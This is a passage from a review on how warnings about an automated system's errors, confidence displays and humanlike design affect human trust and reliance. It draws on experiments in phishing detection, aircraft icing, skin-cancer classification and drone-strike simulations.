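A statement that a system makes mistakes lowers trust only among people who expected fewer mistakes, and some people expect more. *A Human Information-Processing Analysis of Online Deception Detection* (Proctor and Li, 2016) describes an experiment in which an automated assistant helped people identify phishing emails, fraudulent messages that try to extract passwords and other sensitive information. Participants underestimated the assistant's reliability even after the researchers had told them what it was. An accurate error rate is lower than users like these expect. *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with the same kind of task, in which describing the aid's reliability raised people's reported trust.

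The same sentence can therefore warn one user and reassure another. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, even the positive wording acted as a warning. Students who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct later estimated that 35% had been wrong, a higher estimate than in either of the other groups. To predict which effect a stated error rate will have, a designer needs to find out what users already expect.

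A warning can also raise trust by giving a reason for the errors. If users learn that a diagnostic aid sometimes misreads blurred images, they can attribute a failure on a blurred image to that known weakness and go on trusting the aid with sharp ones. Their trust is well calibrated if blur really is the main cause of error. But if the aid often fails on sharp images too, the explanation leads them to trust it too much. Without it, they might have taken the first failure as a sign of wider problems.

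The sceptical instruction in Peters and Scharlau's experiments carried some risk of this kind. Participants told that the AI's errors can be very obvious might have concluded that an answer with no obvious fault was probably right. The two groups reported similar levels of trust, so there is no sign that this happened. But a warning that makes errors sound easy to catch could lead users to check less carefully, particularly those who overestimate their ability to catch them.

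### How long a warning lasts

Psychologists have found that people choose differently when they read about a probability than when they learn it from repeated outcomes, a difference called the description-experience gap. Much of the original research concerned rare events, and Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether the gap also appears when people use an automated aid that makes mistakes fairly often. In their experiments, the description of the aid's reliability corresponds to a general warning, while the "warning" in their title is the aid's alert about a suspicious email.

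Feedback on the task brought people's trust closer to the aid's actual reliability, both in what they reported and in what they did. The description affected only what they reported. Similarly, in Proctor and Li's account of the earlier experiment, the description affected self-reported trust, while feedback affected how reliable people thought the aid was. So an opening statement about reliability may change how people talk about a system without changing how they use it, and even that effect can disappear once they see how the system performs. The fading calculation in the previous section shows how quickly this could happen when most outputs are correct.

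A warning's effect does not always fade with experience, at least over a short period. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the uninformed students followed the bad advice more often in the second half of the AI phase than in the first, while the "20% wrong" group stayed at about the same level, so the warning's effect grew. In the third experiment, errors rose from the first half to the second in both the warned and unwarned groups. The online experiments took about 13 or 14 minutes, and Körber and colleagues' drive was only slightly longer. Peters and Scharlau gave their instruction at the start of the session in which they measured its effect. None of these researchers tested whether a general warning still made a difference the next day.

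Proctor and Li describe another experiment that provides indirect evidence over a longer period. People judged webpages with the help of a phishing warning, then without it after a short distracting task, and again a week later. Some of the warnings included training in how to recognise a phishing page. People did equally well with all the warnings while they were on screen, but on both later tests, those who had received the training did better than those who had seen the standard Google Chrome warning. The warnings were about dangerous websites rather than the aid's own mistakes, but the results suggest that a warning's effect lasts longer if it teaches people how to spot the problem.

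Designers could instead keep the message in view. Peters and Scharlau suggest that Bo and colleagues' disclaimer may have reduced over-reliance, when their own instruction did not, because it stayed visible. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, including the task and the type of AI, so comparing them can't show whether visibility made the difference. Users may also stop noticing a permanent message. A much better test would give some users the warning once and show others the same warning continuously, over several days.

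### More accurate decisions or less reliance

How much a general warning improves accuracy seems to depend mainly on how well users can do the task without the system. Vicente and Matute's participants could classify nearly every sample correctly, and Körber and colleagues' drivers could avoid the obstacle if they saw it in time. Learning the accuracy of the 20% AI helped Bhattacharya and colleagues' participants for the same reason. Peters and Scharlau's participants were less accurate than the AI for most of the session and could not reliably tell when it was wrong, so scepticism did not help them.

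Direct evidence that warnings replace over-reliance with under-reliance is limited. Peters and Scharlau's sceptical group benefited less from correct advice, though the effect was tiny. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues, which found that people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias. In Perkins and colleagues' robot game, some players turned down good results after a warning. Vicente and Matute also caution that warnings may cause excessive distrust of systems that are better than people.

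Warnings could easily do more harm than these results suggest, because the experiments in which warnings worked best were poorly suited to detecting harm. Rejecting the AI's advice was harmless in Vicente and Matute's task, and Körber and colleagues' drive included no situation in which taking over would have caused an accident. To measure both benefit and harm, researchers need a system that is better than its users overall but worse in some cases, and they need to report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. Peters and Scharlau did this and found almost no effect in either direction.

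The most common problem may be that a warning changes very little. In an experiment described by Vicente and Matute, Vered and colleagues told participants about an AI's limitations and sources of error, and said they could contradict its advice. Participants still followed its incorrect recommendations. Those who had formed a bad first impression of the AI were more reluctant to do so, which again suggests that seeing a system fail has more influence than reading that it might.

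The limited effect of general warnings is a problem for laws that depend on human oversight. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI. The easiest way to remind them is a notice that the system makes mistakes. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had just read such a notice still misclassified 32% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, while people without the AI misclassified only 4% of those samples.

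## Warnings that say when the system is likely to be wrong

Users who are told only that a system makes mistakes still have to work out where the mistakes are. A specific warning helps them do this by naming conditions in which the system tends to fail, such as heavy rain, or by flagging a single case where it is likely to be wrong.

### What each form requires

To warn users about the conditions in which the system is likely to be wrong, developers need separate test results for each condition, such as sharp and blurred photographs. The system needs no information about its own state while it runs, but the user has to notice that a photograph is blurred and remember how blur affects the system's accuracy.

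To flag a case, the system must estimate how likely it is to be wrong at that moment. Sometimes this is easy, as with the GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty, which only had to detect that it had lost its satellite signal. It is much harder for a system that learns from examples. Mehrotra (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, pursues the idea that AI agents could assess their own trustworthiness and explain it to users, who would then adjust how they use the agents, but this depends on the assessment being right.

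*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used a skin cancer classifier that produces two such estimates. Its melanoma score, from 0 to 100, works as a rough measure of confidence, since a score near either end points strongly to one diagnosis. Its reliability score measures how closely the photograph resembles the ones the classifier learned from. The two can conflict, as in the paper's example of a photograph with a melanoma score of 98 and a reliability score of only 11.

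Neither score detects errors directly, and both will miss a confident mistake on a familiar-looking photograph. A warning about conditions can cover some of these mistakes, because testers who know the right answers may find a pattern that the system can't detect. But it can't cover conditions that nobody tested.

### Telling lay users about a model's weakness

Ventura and colleagues used this classifier to test whether naming a weakness in advance improves trust calibration. In October 2025, 418 people in the UK each judged 15 of its predictions. Every prediction came with both scores and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it most, so all participants had a cue to how reliable each prediction was.

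The groups differed only in their introduction. One group saw no example predictions. Three others saw, respectively, two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, and one of each. The limitation group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

For each prediction, participants rated how much they trusted it and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy. Afterwards they filled in a 30-item questionnaire on trust in AI. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between these judgements and six benchmarks of the classifier's performance. The benchmarks included its accuracy on the 15 cases the participant had seen and its recall, the share of actual melanomas it detected. The experiment measured trust but not reliance, because participants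 never had to make a diagnosis or decide whether to accept one.

The limitation group trusted the predictions more than the group without examples did (0.73 against 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1), and their estimates of accuracy were about six percentage points higher. Both differences remained after Ventura and colleagues adjusted for participants' general tendency to trust AI and other background factors, but a similar difference on the questionnaire did not remain. The disclosure therefore did not dampen trust. People may have found the fuller introduction reassuring, or taken the admission of a weakness as a sign of honesty.

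Ventura and colleagues conclude that disclosing limitations affected calibration in the case-by-case judgements. The group warned about limitations differed significantly from the group without examples in how far its trust ratings were from three of the six benchmarks, and in how far its accuracy estimates were from four. But the warned group had also seen examples. A fairer comparison is with the group that saw one confident and one unconfident prediction without the warning, and those two groups did not differ significantly.

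These measures also can't show whether trust fell only where the model was weak, because the benchmarks describe whole sets of cases. Someone who rates every prediction 0.7 when the classifier is right 70% of the time counts as perfectly calibrated, even if they have no idea which predictions are wrong. In Lee and See's terms, the measures capture calibration but not resolution. Some of the 15 cases had conflicting cues, such as a high melanoma score and a low reliability score, and these would allow a better test. Ventura and colleagues have published their data and suggest this analysis for future work.

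The warning was also hard to apply. Users can see that a photograph is blurred, but they cannot tell whether a little more light would have changed the prediction. Small changes could matter for any photograph, so warning users about them is in practice close to giving a general warning.

Ventura and colleagues stress that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they read. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well case-by-case trust was calibrated, and the introduction about 3%. Part of this gap comes from measuring calibration as distance from a benchmark, since that distance would vary from set to set even if everyone gave identical ratings. The cases and the introduction explained similar shares of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, 6.4% and 5.4%.

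*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes an older experiment in which Bagheri and Jamieson told people how an automated aid's reliability depended on context. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel while the automation reset any gauge with an abnormal reading. It sometimes missed one, and the participant then had to step in. Participants learned that it caught either "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of the abnormal readings. They seemed to perform no better than people in a previous study who did not have this information, and their trust was no more appropriate. Comparing separate studies gives only weak evidence, but this comparison offers no more support than Ventura and colleagues' experiment for the idea that telling people when a system is likely to be wrong makes them more discriminating.

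### A display of changing confidence

The evidence is better for flags on single cases, particularly from research on aircraft icing. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an experiment in which 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's condition, and nine had a display of instructions. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots with a display did worse than pilots without one, so they needed to know when to ignore the display. Wrong instructions did more harm than wrong information about the aircraft's condition.

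In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots an aid of this kind, driven by a neural network, for 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Because the first group also had information about reliability, the experiment comes close to directly comparing a general warning with a specific one.

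Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response was not working. This looks more like telling good advice from bad than a general reluctance to follow the aid. But pilots who trusted the aid less overall might also have given up on a failing response sooner. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how often each group followed the aid when it was right and when it was wrong.

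Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, found no such benefit in a consumer decision. Participants chose a Medicare prescription drug plan with the help of a recommendation, and some also saw how confident the system was in it. Price tried several displays, including numbers, bars, colours and facial expressions. None changed trust or performance compared with no confidence display. Participants saw feedback after every choice, and Price suspects they may have relied on what they had learned about the system's reliability rather than on the display.

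Price also argues that extra information helps only people who have attention to spare for it. Someone comparing 15 insurance plans across many features has little to spare, so one more figure may not help. This can't be the whole explanation, because McGuirl and Sarter's pilots, approaching a runway in icing conditions, were busy too. However, they were experts who could see and feel whether the aircraft was responding as it should. A consumer told that a recommendation has a confidence of 40% has much less to check it against.

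### Cars and robots

When an automated car signals that it is uncertain, the warning can prompt the driver to look up before anything goes wrong. Beller and colleagues tested such a signal in a driving simulator, using an icon of a confused face reaching out with open palms. *Automation transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018) tested a display that changed with the level of uncertainty. The display helped drivers calibrate their trust, and they adjusted their behaviour to the different levels. This is a sign of discrimination, because drivers who had only become more cautious would have behaved much the same at every level.

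However, the display increased drivers' workload and interfered with their other tasks, even though freeing people for other tasks is one of the main attractions of an automated car. Okamura and Yamada tried to avoid the drawbacks of a constant display by giving a cue only when the user appeared to be over-trusting the system.

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) reports an experiment in which people supervised a robot moving through a grid. They could leave it in automatic mode or control it themselves. Some robots gave informed predictions of how well they would do, some gave random predictions, and some gave none. How much people controlled the robot themselves varied with the predictions, and teams failed less often with informed predictions than with none.

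The random reports are a useful control because they could make people more watchful but could not help them judge when to step in. If informed reports reduce failures more than random ones, the added benefit must come from their content. However, the significant reduction in failures was between informed reports and no reports, so some of the benefit may have come from reminding people that the robot could fail.

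### Which figures help

A system can express its chance of error in several ways, and Du and colleagues compared three. They illustrate the difference with an airport scanner that sounds an alarm for 95% of bags containing a threat and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, 10,000 bags would on average produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
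| **Threat** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **No threat** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The overall likelihood of success is the share of all bags that the scanner classifies correctly. The hit rate is the share of threats that set off the alarm, and the correct rejection rate is the share of harmless bags that don't. All three are 95% here. The predictive values are the probabilities that the scanner is right, given its response. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a threat is 95/590, or about 16%. When it is silent, the probability that the bag is harmless is 9,405/9,410, or about 99.95%.

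An officer who hears an alarm needs the 16%. With only the hit rate, they also have to know how rare threats are and combine the two figures using Bayes' theorem:

P(threat | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

Few people can do this in their heads. Many ignore the rarity of threats or confuse the hit rate with the probability they want.

In Du and colleagues' experiment, about 60 students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an imperfect detector searched drone photographs for people. They could see only one display at a time, and each switch took half a second, so checking the photographs took time away from tracking. Those who knew the predictive values or the overall likelihood used the detector more appropriately and scored higher than those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates. Du and colleagues had expected the predictive values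 to help most, because they distinguish between an alarm and silence, but in their conclusion they favoured both the predictive values and the overall likelihood without ranking them.

These figures help people decide when a check is worth the time, but not which alarms are true, because the same 16% applies to every alarm. The officer can't know which 16 bags in every 100 alarms to check without checking the others, although Du and colleagues suggest that only 16 need checking, leaving aside the serious consequences of a missed threat.

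Showing a likelihood that varies from case to case could help with that, but the evidence is mixed. Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Neyedli and colleagues in which people identified soldiers with an imperfect aid. Participants distinguished friend from foe better when the display combined the aid's identification with its reliability than when it showed the two separately. Fletcher and colleagues used rings on a simulated sonar display to show how likely each signal was to be a target, but this did not improve people's overall ability to tell targets from noise.

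Display layout may explain some of the inconsistency. *Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty* (2025) reports that participants appeared to use likelihood cues effectively only when the display integrated them with the raw information. Where that isn't possible, the paper recommends a plain yes-or-no cue. People can weigh a warning against the evidence when they see both together, but a percentage elsewhere on the screen is one more thing to remember.

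### False alarms

The airport arithmetic also applies to a system that warns about its own errors, with errors replacing threats in the table and flags replacing alarms. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time and flags 95% of its errors and 5% of its correct outputs. Only about 16% of the flagged outputs are wrong, so the system is right on 84% of them. By the break-even reasoning described earlier, a user who is right 75% of the time should accept even the flagged outputs if the only alternative is to decide alone.

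The flags can still be useful if they prompt a check that is more reliable than the user's unaided answer, such as measuring again or consulting a second source.

Users also find that about five out of six warnings were unnecessary. If they start ignoring warnings, they will usually be right, but they will miss the real error behind one warning in six. Issuing fewer warnings would make each one more credible but let more errors through. The right threshold depends on how much worse an error is than an unnecessary check, which differs between a film recommendation and a cancer diagnosis.

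### When silence looks like safety

Flagging some cases also changes how users treat the others. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses Meyer's distinction between compliance, which is how people respond to an alarm, and reliance, which is how they behave when the system is silent. Reliance here has a narrower meaning than accepting a system's output in general. Different factors affect compliance and reliance, so people who learn to respond better to warnings may still not act well when there is no warning.

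Signal detection theory can measure how people respond to a system's alarms and to its silence. People usually need less evidence to conclude that something is wrong after an alarm than after silence. The larger this difference, the more weight they give to the system. For example, someone who questions an unflagged output only when it is absurd leaves nearly all the checking to the system.

In the earlier worked example, flagging 80% of the hard cases and 10% of the ordinary ones leaves 76 cases unflagged. The system gets about 70 of these right, or 92%, compared with 82% of all cases. The absence of a flag is therefore evidence that an output is right, and users should trust unflagged outputs more, but about six of the 76 are still wrong.

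Suppose that users without flags check every output and catch some share k of the system's 18 errors without spoiling any correct answers. They get 82 + 18k cases right. If flags lead them to stop checking unflagged outputs and decide only the flagged cases themselves, they get 87.6 right. The flags therefore do more harm than good when k is above about 0.31. Users who caught a third of the errors through routine checks, for example, would have done slightly better without the warnings. An overall score can hide the loss on unflagged cases, since gains on flagged cases may outweigh it.

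A list of known weaknesses carries the same risk. In the earlier example, users know that an aid misreads blurred images, so they trust it too much with sharp ones.

Sometimes the absence of a warning carries no information, as with the depth alarm on the Royal Majesty. A display that distinguishes "checked, no problem found" from "not checked" would prevent some mistakes of this kind. Stating what share of errors the flags catch also helps.

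Some systems give one kind of response that deserves complete trust. Du and colleagues describe a combat identification aid that Wang and colleagues tested. The aid was always right when it identified a soldier as friendly, but when it answered "unknown", the soldier could be friendly, hostile or neutral. Users should treat the two answers very differently, and a single reliability figure for the whole aid would hide the difference between them.

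### When the user can't do better

A flag warns users that the system may be wrong but doesn't give them the right answer. Participants in the *Selective Access* experiment were most likely to turn to the aid when the raw information was highly uncertain. If the aid is uncertain in the same situations, users will see its warning when they are least able to manage without the aid. Expertise doesn't always solve this problem. In the earlier icing experiment, wrong information was especially harmful when the pilots were unfamiliar with the icing.

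Suppose the user in the worked example is right on only 30% of the hard cases, the same as the system. If the user then decides alone on the 24 flagged cases, the total falls from 82 correct to about 80, even though the flags are as accurate as before.

If the user instead passes the flagged cases to a specialist who is right 90% of the time, the total rises to about 91. Laypeople using a skin cancer app can't diagnose a flagged lesion themselves, but they can take a sharper photograph or see a doctor. A warning that suggests one of these steps is more useful to them than one that only reports low confidence, provided the doctor has time to see 24 of every hundred patients.

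## How people trust humanlike agents

Most of the warnings described so far came from an experimenter or appeared as a label or a gauge. When the system itself gives the warning, users may respond partly as they would to a person admitting a weakness. How much they do this depends on how they think about machines, and researchers have two competing theories about that.

### Social rules or a separate standard

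Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that people treat computers as "social actors", applying to them the social rules they use with one another. A name, a voice or a polite phrase can be enough to prompt this, even if users don't believe the computer is human. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) describes how users who recognise such cues may assume that the machine also has humanlike abilities, and trust it more.

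According to the rival theory, people judge machines by a separate standard. They expect a machine to be almost perfect, so when it makes a mistake they trust it too little. They are more forgiving of a human adviser because they expected some mistakes.

In *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022) asked which of these patterns a humanlike robot would produce. Participants did mental arithmetic or identified emotions in photographs of faces after seeing the answers of a partner presented as an AI, a human or a social robot. The partner got the first 12 problems right, the next 12 wrong and the last 12 right.

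Among the 156 people whose data Maehigashi and colleagues analysed, trust in the AI was higher than trust in the human during the first 12 problems, and apparently fell further when the errors began. Before the first problem, trust in the AI was higher only for arithmetic, where people had most reason to expect a perfect machine. These results fit the separate standard. Trust in the robot was between trust in the other two, but none of the significant differences between partners involved the robot, and participants saw only a picture of it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that a humanlike body could reduce both over-trust and under-trust.

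The theories predict different reactions to warnings. If people expect a machine to be almost perfect, a warning from a machinelike agent is surprising and could lower trust as sharply as an error would. The same words from a humanlike agent would surprise them less. But if people apply social rules to every computer, they will interpret both warnings much as they would a colleague's, and a face or a voice will only strengthen that tendency.

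### Whether trust in humanlike agents lasts longer

De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Almost Human* that both theories could be right, depending on how humanlike the agent is. In three experiments, participants received advice from a computer, an avatar (an on-screen character) or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the agent was more humanlike, an effect the researchers call trust resilience. The effect was stronger when there was more uncertainty. When the agents also behaved in humanlike ways to repair trust, the differences between them largely disappeared.

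Resilient trust is useful when a good system makes an occasional mistake, but in these experiments the advice was getting worse, so trust should have fallen. Suppose both agents' reliability drops to 50%, and users' estimates of it drop to 55% for the computer and 75% for the avatar. A user who is right 65% of the time alone would rightly ignore the computer but keep following the avatar. The slower decline in trust would be an advantage only if trust in the computer had fallen below its actual reliability.

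The result for repair suggests that an agent's behaviour can matter as much as its appearance. This complicates any experiment on warnings, because admitting a weakness is humanlike behaviour, and a plain computer that does it may seem less like a machine.

A later replication casts doubt on trust resilience. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, asked 60 people to guess the meaning of 96 foreign words. For each word, participants guessed alone, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and gave a final answer. Everyone worked with four agents (a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer), whose accuracy fell from 100% to 67.5%, then to 50% and then to 0%. The decline in trust varied by agent, but there was little evidence that trust was resilient for any of them.

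Hapsari and colleagues published this result as an abstract without effect sizes, so it is hard to tell whether they ruled out a useful amount of resilience or only failed to detect it. If they spread the words evenly, each participant judged six words for each agent at each level of accuracy. People who had watched one agent get worse may also have expected the next one to get worse. Still, an effect that depends on such details is a poor basis for predicting how people will respond to a warning.

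Humanlikeness might make trust more fragile. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, people are more averse to betrayal when they think the other party makes its own decisions. If an AI seems able to decide for itself, its failure may feel more like a betrayal than a fault in a tool.

Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In one, participants played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side can cooperate or take advantage of the other, against an AI agent. People playing a humanlike agent cooperated less as the game went on, while those playing a robotic one did not change. Scott-Sharoni had predicted that people would retaliate against a humanlike agent that failed to cooperate.

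This need not contradict trust resilience. An agent that refuses to cooperate seems selfish, while one that mistranslates a word only seems mistaken. People may be quicker to forgive a humanlike agent for a mistake and slower to forgive it for selfishness. In that case, a warning could help if it leads users to see a later failure as a mistake the agent had honestly warned them about.

### Liking an agent and following its advice

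The evidence that human cues change what people say about an agent is stronger than the evidence that they change what people do. Kulms and Kopp (2019), in *More human-likeness, more trust?*, compared a computer, a virtual character and a human as partners in a cooperative task. People reported more trust in the more humanlike partners, but only the quality of the advice affected how likely they were to take it.

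The kind of task may explain part of this result. *Trust in interdependent and task-oriented human-computer cooperation* (Kulms, 2018) describes experiments in which a person and a computer solve a Tetris-like puzzle together. Players can often see whether a suggested move fits, so they have little need to judge the adviser by its face. Human cues could matter more when users can't check the advice, which would agree with the finding in *Almost Human* that uncertainty increased the differences between agents.

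In two of Scott-Sharoni's experiments, reported liking and behaviour moved in opposite directions. In one, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they rated the agent, the less often they changed their answers. In the other, an AI voice gave its view on moral questions, such as what to do after a restaurant undercharges you. People liked the humanlike voice better but followed the robotic one more.

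Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias, which Georgia Tech defines as the tendency to see machines as more objective than humans. That fits the separate standard for machines. But the trivia result, as the university describes it, is a correlation with participants' own ratings. People who were unimpressed by the answers may have found the agent more human as a result. In a fourth experiment, a self-driving car simulation, people did not consistently obey either kind of agent. The university's account doesn't give sample sizes or effect sizes.

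It presents lower compliance as a drawback, because some systems, such as robotic guide dogs, are safe only if people follow them. Lower compliance would protect users of a system that is often wrong. It could also weaken warnings such as "check this yourself," since people who ignore an agent's other advice may ignore those too.

Carter and colleagues' review of earlier research found that human cues generally had small and inconsistent effects. They describe Yee and colleagues' meta-analysis of 25 studies, in which adding a humanlike face explained about 2% of the variation in reported trust and the same share in behaviour. Making the face more realistic explained about 1% of the variation in reported trust, with no corresponding effect on behaviour. Later results are mixed. A photograph of a young female doctor made younger people trust and use a medical app more, but had no such effect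 on older people. Experiments with a bomb disposal robot, a drone that searched for potholes and an industrial robot found no effect on behaviour.

Some of these null results may mean only that the cues failed to make the machine seem human. In *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether a hypothetical nuclear reactor was safe or in danger, with and without an automated aid. The human cues did not make the aid seem more human or improve trust. An experiment like this can show that a simple design change doesn't work, but it reveals little about how people treat an agent that does seem human.

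### Too much trust and too little

More trust in a humanlike agent is an improvement only if people trusted it too little before. An online experiment tested this with participants who classified images over five rounds alongside an automated target-detection system. Before each round, they decided how many images to hand over to the system, which had either low or high reliability and communicated in either a humanlike or a machinelike style. The researchers defined appropriate trust as handing over the number of images that would give the best result, and they compared participants' choices with that number.

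Style and reliability both affected how humanlike and trustworthy the system seemed. But people trusted it too much when its reliability was low and too little when its reliability was high.

A hypothetical example shows how the same habit can lead to both errors. Suppose a user has 50 images. The user is right on 75% of the first 20 they take on, then runs short of time and guesses, with a 50% chance of being right. One system is right 60% of the time and the other 90%.

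| Images handed over | Expected correct with the 60% system | Expected correct with the 90% system |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33.0 | 42.0 |
| 40 | 31.5 | 43.5 |
| 50 | 30.0 | 45.0 |

The user should hand over 30 images to the weaker system and all 50 to the stronger one. Someone who hands over 40 to each over-trusts the first and under-trusts the second. Lee and See call it poor resolution when a large difference in reliability barely changes the user's behaviour. A warning that made everyone hand over ten fewer images would help users of the weaker system as much as it harmed users of the stronger one. A friendlier style that made everyone hand over ten more would do the reverse.

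*Human or Machine?*, Bailey's (2025) doctoral thesis on human-AI teams, found that humanlike design could increase trust, but the effect depended on the AI's reliability. Giving an unreliable AI human cues created a risk of over-trust. The effects of emojis in the AI's messages also varied with its reliability. These findings imply that a warning matters most when designers have given an unreliable system a friendly manner.

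### A robot that called itself fallible

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the agents themselves gave a general warning. In each of 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking the people in each image as enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot then gave its own opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

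The robot gave random opinions, disagreeing with participants in half of the rounds whether or not they were right. Beforehand, it had said that it was programmed to process this kind of imagery but could make mistakes, and had stressed that the final decision was theirs. The researchers had also shown participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to make them take the task seriously.

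The first experiment, with 135 students, compared a life-sized humanoid robot in the room with the same robot projected on a screen. The robot's physical presence made no difference to the students' decisions. The second experiment had 423 online participants and three on-screen agents. The first agent was the humanoid, with facial expressions, gestures and spoken reactions to participants' choices. The second was a machine with cameras that spoke in the same way. The third was the same machine, but it gave its opinions during the task only in a text box.

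| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

There were only two possible answers, so the robot's objection was right only when the participant was wrong. About 28% of its objections were right in the first experiment and 35% in the second. Participants were somewhat less likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one, but they still gave up many correct ones.

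Deferring to the robot made sense given what participants believed, based on the comparison between P_trust and P_self. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. In fact, the robot was right half the time, while participants were right about two thirds of the time. They had little chance to discover this because they received no feedback on their accuracy. The robot's admission that it was fallible evidently did not make them rate its ability below their own.

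Every robot in both of Holbrook and colleagues' experiments warned people that it was fallible. Without an unwarned group, the experiments can't show whether the warning reduced reliance a little, increased it or had no effect. The robot had also claimed to be programmed for the task, which may have offset the warning. The results do show that people can defer heavily to a humanlike agent that has admitted its fallibility, even in a task they take seriously.

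The agent's humanlikeness made little difference. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9% of disputed answers with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the machine that used a text box. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that humanlike conversation, largely regardless of appearance, modestly increases trust. They tested how much more often people changed their answers after disagreement than after agreement, and found significant differences between the agents. The reversals after disagreement are less convincing taken alone, because the 2.8-point gap between the humanoid and the text-box machine would be only about 1.2 standard errors even if each participant's six disputed answers were independent.

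The comparison also can't show whether people respond differently to a warning from a humanlike agent. All three agents explained the task aloud in the same way, and the two machines looked identical, so the machines differed only after the warning. Participants also saw little difference in humanlikeness between the agents, rating the humanoid 2.61 out of 5 and the text-box machine 2.30.

### When a human cue carries information

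Human cues can improve calibration if they carry information about the system's reliability. Carter and colleagues tested this with 98 students who identified the type and heading of ships seen through a simulated submarine periscope. An automated adviser called SAM was right about all the ships in clear weather, half of those in haze and none of those in fog. It appeared either as a humanoid robot or as a camera lens. The researchers chose the humanoid picture that 50 online raters had most often picked as the more competent and trustworthy of two robots.

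SAM also had one of three voices. One was a monotone, and another rose and fell at random. The third fell when SAM was right and rose, as if asking a question, on whichever part of its answer was wrong. Participants found both varied voices more human than the monotone, but only the third improved their reported trust, how accurately they accepted or rejected advice, and their confidence in the advice they accepted. They also found the humanoid picture more human than the lens, but there was no evidence that it affected any of these three measures.

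The informative voice was in effect a perfect specific warning, because it rose on every error and never on a correct answer. No real system could provide that. Also, no group received the same information through a light or a written label, so a plain signal might have worked just as well. The random voice was still a useful control, because it sounded human but gave no information about SAM's accuracy, and it didn't help.

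Carter and colleagues expect a humanlike appearance to have less influence as users learn how the system performs. They cite an experiment in which newcomers trusted a robot more if it moved its head like a person, until they better understood what it could do. If so, designers have most reason to worry about a misleading appearance during early use. But Holbrook and colleagues' participants had no feedback to learn from, and neither do many users of real systems.

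### Four predictions for a warning

None of these experiments varied both the agent's humanlikeness and whether it gave a warning. Their results and the two theories lead to four rival predictions. Jensen and Khan (2022) directly examined trust dampening by humanlike agents in *I'm Only Human*, a phrase people use both to admit a weakness and to excuse it.

Users may find an admission of doubt more credible when it comes from a humanlike agent. If they think of the agent as knowing its own abilities, they may take its doubts as seriously as a colleague's. People also have little reason to understate their own abilities, and users may assume the same of the agent. They would then lower their estimate of its accuracy more than if a machinelike agent had used the same words.

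Users may instead take the warning as modesty. Competent people often say "I could be wrong" out of politeness, and listeners learn to discount it. They would be less likely to discount the same statement from a machine, because they don't expect machines to be polite. Taking the warning as modesty could explain why people relied heavily on Holbrook and colleagues' robot even though it described itself as fallible, but an unshakeable belief in machines would explain it equally well.

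The admission could also raise trust by making the agent seem honest, even if it seems less able. To test this, researchers would have to measure perceived honesty and ability separately, as Esterwood and Robert did in an experiment on how robots can repair trust. Humanlike cues could make the agent seem more honest. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) distinguishes cognitive trust, based on a judgement of ability and reliability, from affective trust, based on warmth and emotional bonds. It describes research in which humanlike faces and voices made AI systems seem both warmer and more competent, and the warmth suggested good intentions.

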